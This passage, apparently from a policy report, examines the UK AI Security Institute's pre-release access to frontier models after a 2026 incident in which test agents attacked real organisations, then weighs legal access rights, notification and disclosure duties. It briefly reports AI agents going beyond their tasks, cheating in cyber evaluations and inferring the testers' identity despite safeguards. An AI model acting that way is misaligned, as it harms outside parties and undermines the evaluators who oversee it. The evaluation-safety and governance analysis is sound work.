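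AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement. Its own research had given it reasons to reconsider sooner. In April it reported that an AI agent in a test environment had inferred the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite measures meant to prevent this. A week before the accident came to light, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

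In the model, the accident raises C, because a lab that shares a stronger model now risks it causing trouble from a system the lab doesn't control. The institute also paused its highest-risk cyber tests, which lowers T while the pause lasts. Modest changes in both numbers are enough to make a comfortable arrangement fragile. If C rises from 10 to 11 and T falls from 6 to 4, the net cost of access goes from 4 to 7, and the smallest d that keeps access going rises from 0.5 to about 0.88.

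The pause overlapped with Anthropic's decision not to share Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. A lab might see less point in giving its strongest hacking model to an institute that had suspended its riskiest hacking tests. But no one has publicly given this as Anthropic's reason, and the American policy explains the decision better. The institute also continued some work on new models, since on 28 September it published results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations.

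On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes, which several of its teams made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

- The institute controls agents' internet access more tightly. In August it had said that staff would in future have to justify allowing any access at all.
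- It monitors tests as they run, so that it can flag or block an agent's actions at the time. In July it had found out afterwards, from general security monitoring.
- It has reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. It had promised to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

AISI called this the first phase of the work. In August it had said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still settling the scope. An outside review matters because a lab has no right to inspect a government's test systems. Without one, the lab would have to take the institute's word that those systems are safe, much as the institute often has to take the lab's word.

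### What the accident did to trust

Both companies responded politely. Anthropic told Reuters it was "grateful to the UK AISI for their leadership on this incident", according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). OpenAI called for the industry and outside evaluators to work together on better standards for test environments.

The labs could not easily criticize the government for the accident, because their own tests had gone wrong too. Anthropic had just disclosed three break-ins by its own models, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 cyber test runs, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If only the government's tests had gone wrong, the labs would have had a strong argument for refusing it access to their models. Instead, the accident looked like a problem for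 everyone who tests powerful agents.

Narayan defended the institute in a statement to The Indian Express, saying that finding and sharing new behaviour like this was exactly what it was set up to do. That is a fair defence of the discovery, but it leaves out the part the institute's own choices played. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were. This seems unlikely, because an institute helping the labs to advertise would hardly have published a 35-page technical report that listed its own decisions among the possible causes.

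The companies' later conduct is better evidence of trust than their statements. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the disclosure and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although its own model had been involved. On 23 October AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had ignored the limits of its task, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Both concerned a model the institute already had, so they are weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would hand over its next one.

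The institute's openness probably helped preserve the cooperation. It contacted GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, before publishing. It embarrassed the labs by naming both models, but they could see that it had also described its own mistakes. If a newspaper had uncovered the accident first, the labs would have had reason to wonder what else the institute was hiding.

Restricting internet access can make a test safer but less like a real attack, so the test may measure less of what a model can do. Safer tests also take time to prepare and check, and the institute has very little time when a lab hands over a model a week before launch.

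## Whether a legal right of access would serve better

After the interruption of September 2026, a law requiring labs to grant access seems the simplest way to make that access reliable. The argument for such a law depends on four claims: voluntary access has gaps, a legal duty would close them, Britain could enforce that duty on foreign companies, and the benefits would remain despite any loss of candour. The European Union already has a power of this kind, and members of Congress have proposed one.

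### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can begin by asking for documents. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

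The Commission can then ask for access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code", and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. However, it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably can't demand a model that its developer hasn't released. The EU's code of practice covers testing before release, but it asks labs to give access to independent evaluators, not the Commission. The Commission's legal right therefore resembles the access Google voluntarily gave UK AISI to Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release.

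There appears to be no public case of the Commission using this power in its first four months. That is too short a time to judge the power, since an investigation would normally start with documents. Labs may also cooperate to avoid a formal demand.

### The American bills

The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would apply before release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. They would have to do so again after substantial changes to the model. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

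In general, a developer could release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A British law would need a similar rule, because otherwise a shortage of testers could hold up a launch indefinitely.

A different bill, the Great American AI Act, relies more on private auditors. Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, published a discussion draft in June. It would give CAISI a basis in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report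 critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Neither bill has become law.

### British proposals

According to the Society for Computers & Law's website, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called in 2024 for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, although it thought warnings of threats to human existence were exaggerated.

Ritchie and colleagues proposed a fuller scheme in 2025. A new regulator would oversee developers that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, for example 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to avoid intolerable risks to society, protect their models from theft and give the regulator relevant information. The regulator would set the goals and let developers decide how to meet them.

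In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal right of access as one of ten gaps. The other gaps included the lack of safety evidence before release, the lack of controls on models that companies use internally, and the lack of a power to halt deployment. Parliament could therefore let officials see a model without letting them stop its release.

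Commentators disagree about what the government's own proposal, the October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would do. Smith thinks it would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere. Miller, who works for a security company, describes in *Cyber security* a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which people lost control of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller recounts that when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her.

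Miller's reading fits better with the government's stated aim of learning how AI incidents happen. Even on Smith's reading, a developer would fall within the bill because an essential service used its model, which normally happens after release. Neither reading therefore gives UK AISI a clear right to test a model before release. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Those powers would not help ministers find out which systems pose such risks.

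### Whether the gaps justify a law

The two best-documented gaps in voluntary access are Google's late sharing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's decision not to share Mythos 5.1.

Narayan's defence is that Britain still gets better access than any other country outside the United States. That might make up for missing a few models, but both of these gaps involved models that a government would particularly want to see. Labs did share other flagships, such as GPT-6 Astra.

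Supporters of a law can argue that, even if labs usually grant access, the labs or Washington decide when to make exceptions, and ministers have no remedy when they do. The gaps justify looking for a better arrangement, but they don't show that a statute would be one.

### What a duty would close

A law that only required labs to "provide access" would achieve little, because a lab could comply by sending the commercial version, with its safeguards on, a few days before launch. The law would need to set a minimum testing period and require labs to supply a version without refusals for capability tests and the final version for safeguard tests. Even a few days with the final version of GPT-5.5 would have let officials check whether OpenAI's repair worked. The law would also need to state which models it covers and define release, so that a company couldn't avoid the duty by calling a launch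 a "preview".

Ritchie and colleagues' computing threshold would stop labs from deciding which models are "frontier". But the threshold may go out of date, because newer models gain much of their ability from computing power used after training. Ritchie and colleagues accept that it would need adjusting and that a regulator may also have to look at capabilities. A regulator could update the threshold and any capability criteria more easily than Parliament.

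UK AISI would also need enough staff to use the right, and it has only about 100 technical staff. OpenAI and Anthropic released five models between 1 and 22 September 2026. If each had required 20 business days of testing, all five tests would have overlapped. The institute would have to skip some models or test them lightly, much as it does now, but it would make that choice itself.

A legal duty tied to a model's release would not cover the months when a company uses the model internally. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that companies should notify their government before large training runs, and that regulators might eventually approve those runs in advance. Britain could pass such a rule, but Narayan told MPs that none of the three main labs trains its models in Britain, so the rule would apply to few training runs. The United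 States is better placed to enforce one.

### Enforcing it on foreign companies

Most of the leading developers are based outside Britain, but a British law could still apply to them if they sell in Britain, as the EU's law does to those that sell in the EU. It would be easiest to apply to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

A company could respond to a legal right of access by leaving the British market or launching there later, which Ritchie and colleagues call regulatory flight. They contrast it with the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they can't afford to lose European customers. They think a "London effect" is less likely because Britain's market is smaller.

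According to figures Smith cites, 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in Britain and 11% in the EU, which gives some idea of the risk. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other causes must explain much of its 7%. The four-point difference is a rough guide to the effect heavier rules might have, but the EU also differs from Britain in its data protection and competition rules.

Ritchie and colleagues would discourage companies from leaving Britain by building on what companies already do and by aligning British rules with the EU's. That works for safety plans and documents but less well for early access, because models go to independent evaluators under the EU's code and would go to the government under a British law. If Britain accepted the same evaluators' reports, companies would have less reason to leave, but UK AISI would lose the direct access that the law was meant to secure.

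A legal right of access would be almost impossible to enforce against companies that publish a model's weights and do no business in Britain. British firms could download the model, and Britain might never be able to collect a fine from the developer. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on a developer's compliance. The United States could do this through its export controls, but Britain couldn't do it alone.

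### Whether labs would become less candid

UK AISI's deepest known access was to OpenAI's biological safeguards, and it came from cooperation that would have been hard to write into a statute. A lab under a legal duty might have its lawyers handle requests instead of its engineers, and hand over only what the law required.

To prevent this, Ritchie and colleagues would keep UK AISI separate from the regulator, as a source of expertise like the National Cyber Security Centre. But they also want the institute to inform the regulator's work, so a lab would still have reason to be careful about what it told the testers. Parliament could reduce this problem by barring the regulator from punishing a lab on the basis of anything it volunteered beyond the legal minimum. By contrast, the American AI Security Act would have the NSA both examine the model and make the recommendations on which its release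 depends.

The loss of candour would probably be smaller in safeguard testing than in capability testing, because labs benefit directly when testers find faults they can fix. Anthropic's September pledge to admit embedded evaluators included desks, access badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges three months after the sponsors of the Great American AI Act proposed compulsory audits, so the prospect of a law had not made them more guarded, though a law in force might.

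UK AISI doesn't seem to have feared this loss of candour in 2024, when officials told Hersey that legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. A law would also stay in force when ministers, directors and chief executives changed, although Parliament could repeal it. The candour objection is therefore only a weak argument against a law, though it is a good reason to design one carefully.

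### A law tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1

If Britain had required labs to share a model 20 business days before the public could use it there, Google would have had to hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 February 2025 to release it in Britain on 25 March, as it did. It could instead have launched elsewhere first and made British users wait up to four weeks. Google had too much business in Britain to ignore the law, and calling the model a "preview" would not have exempted it if the law had defined release as public availability. Such a law would have solved this case, though nobody can know whether early testing would have found anything important.

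The same law would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model at its release, so Anthropic wasn't supplying it in Britain and would have had no duty to share it there.

Parliament could pass a broader law requiring any lab that sells in Britain to share all its new models, including those it sells only abroad. If the most likely explanation of the Mythos 5.1 decision is right, Anthropic would then have had to choose between British law and the wishes of its own government. Britain could have fined the company or blocked its other products, which would have hurt British customers. Anthropic would probably have obeyed Washington, given the June suspension of its models.

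Models on general sale fall between these cases. If the White House only asks a lab to wait, a British statute could strengthen the lab's position by letting it tell American officials that it had no legal choice. But the lab could also satisfy both governments by delaying its British launch until the Americans had finished and UK AISI had then run its own tests.

If the American bill and a British law both passed, the two reviews could run one after the other. Thirty days for the NSA followed by 20 business days for UK AISI comes to about 58 days, or 88 with the NSA's extension, which is longer than the gap between OpenAI's two Astra releases. Labs could accept two reviews much more easily if they ran at the same time, but that would need American consent.

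### Notification, disclosure, contracts and a treaty

Ministers could also choose something between a full right of access and the present arrangement.

| Option | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mythos 5.1, if Washington asked for the delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access before release in Britain | Solved | Not solved, because Anthropic did not release it in Britain | Labs may delay British launches |
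| Duty to notify before release | Officials could have asked for it in time | Helps only if the duty covers releases abroad | The lab can still refuse |
| Duty to disclose whether access was given | Google would have had to admit the gap at launch | Same, if the duty covers releases abroad | Testers get no model |
| Access as a condition of government contracts | Solved only if Google valued the contracts enough | Unlikely to outweigh American pressure | Covers only companies that want to sell to the state |
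| Agreement with Washington | No effect | Solved if the White House kept to it | Does not oblige the lab to share |

A duty to notify would be the lightest legal change. The EU already requires developers to tell the Commission when a model reaches a certain level of training compute. Under a British version, a lab would tell officials in confidence that a launch was coming, and the officials could then ask for access to the model. If the lab refused, there would at least be a record of it. Labs might worry about leaked launch dates, but UK AISI already keeps similar secrets.

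A duty to disclose would put pressure on labs through customers, journalists and MPs. Ministers could already name the labs that withhold models, as a Commons committee asked in 2024, but they have preferred not to. A legal duty would take that decision away from ministers. The duty would have to cover how long testing lasted and which version the testers had. Otherwise, a lab could report a token test as full access.

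The government might not need a new law to make access a condition of its contracts, but it has weakened its position by keeping its memorandum with Google DeepMind separate from decisions on contracts. Under British procurement law, conditions should also generally be proportionate and related to what the government is buying. A department could reasonably insist on testing a model it planned to use, but it would have more trouble demanding access to all the supplier's other models. Another difficulty is that the government is now accepting the companies' products as contributions to a public project, the Biosecurity Lab.

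Only an agreement with Washington would directly address the Mythos 5.1 problem. It could name UK AISI among the "trusted partners" in the American review process, or allow British and American testers to work at the same time. The two countries' institutes already had an agreement to share access, but it did not prevent the interruption, so a new one would need to bind the White House as well.

A formal treaty would normally need US Senate approval, and a president could abandon a less formal agreement. The October restoration seems to have been less formal than either, since Narayan announced no written text. British ministers could also ask the American bill's sponsors to add a clause letting allied testers work during the NSA's review.

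A wider international agreement would take longer. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers under his proposed Manchester Compact, and the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, who led a Commons debate on AI risks on 19 November, has pressed for common international standards, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Independent experts could check developers without any government getting access to the models. Belfield proposes an international agency that would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance, but he expects building such institutions to take years or decades.

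### Why labs and ministers may prefer the voluntary form

Labs have good reasons to prefer voluntary access. They can choose the timing, protect a sensitive launch and refuse tests they think are badly designed. If Britain could demand access to every model for four weeks, other governments might pass the same law, and a company could face a dozen reviews of one product. A lab may also want to avoid being caught between conflicting British and American laws.

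But labs don't all prefer the voluntary form. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 Amodei responded to the American executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. His proposal would not necessarily give the British government a right of access, because the third parties need not be governments.

Ministers value how voluntary access sets Britain apart from the EU. UK AISI helps Britain play a different political role from the EU, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and Burnham has presented the country as an "honest broker" between nations on AI. A law aimed at American companies could make that role harder and irritate the White House, whose consent Britain needs. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks argued that "heavy-handed regulation" would harm British competitiveness, as Infosecurity Magazine's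 *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported.

Ministers may also have a less public reason to keep access voluntary. Under the present arrangement, they can blame the lab if a dangerous model causes harm. If they had a legal right to see the model, people would ask why they had not used that right, or why they had not sought the power to stop the release.

Most of these reasons weigh more heavily against a full right of access than against notification or disclosure. A confidential notice would not delay a launch, and a public statement that UK AISI had or had not tested a model would not require a lab to defy the US government. Ministers could adopt both and still keep access voluntary.
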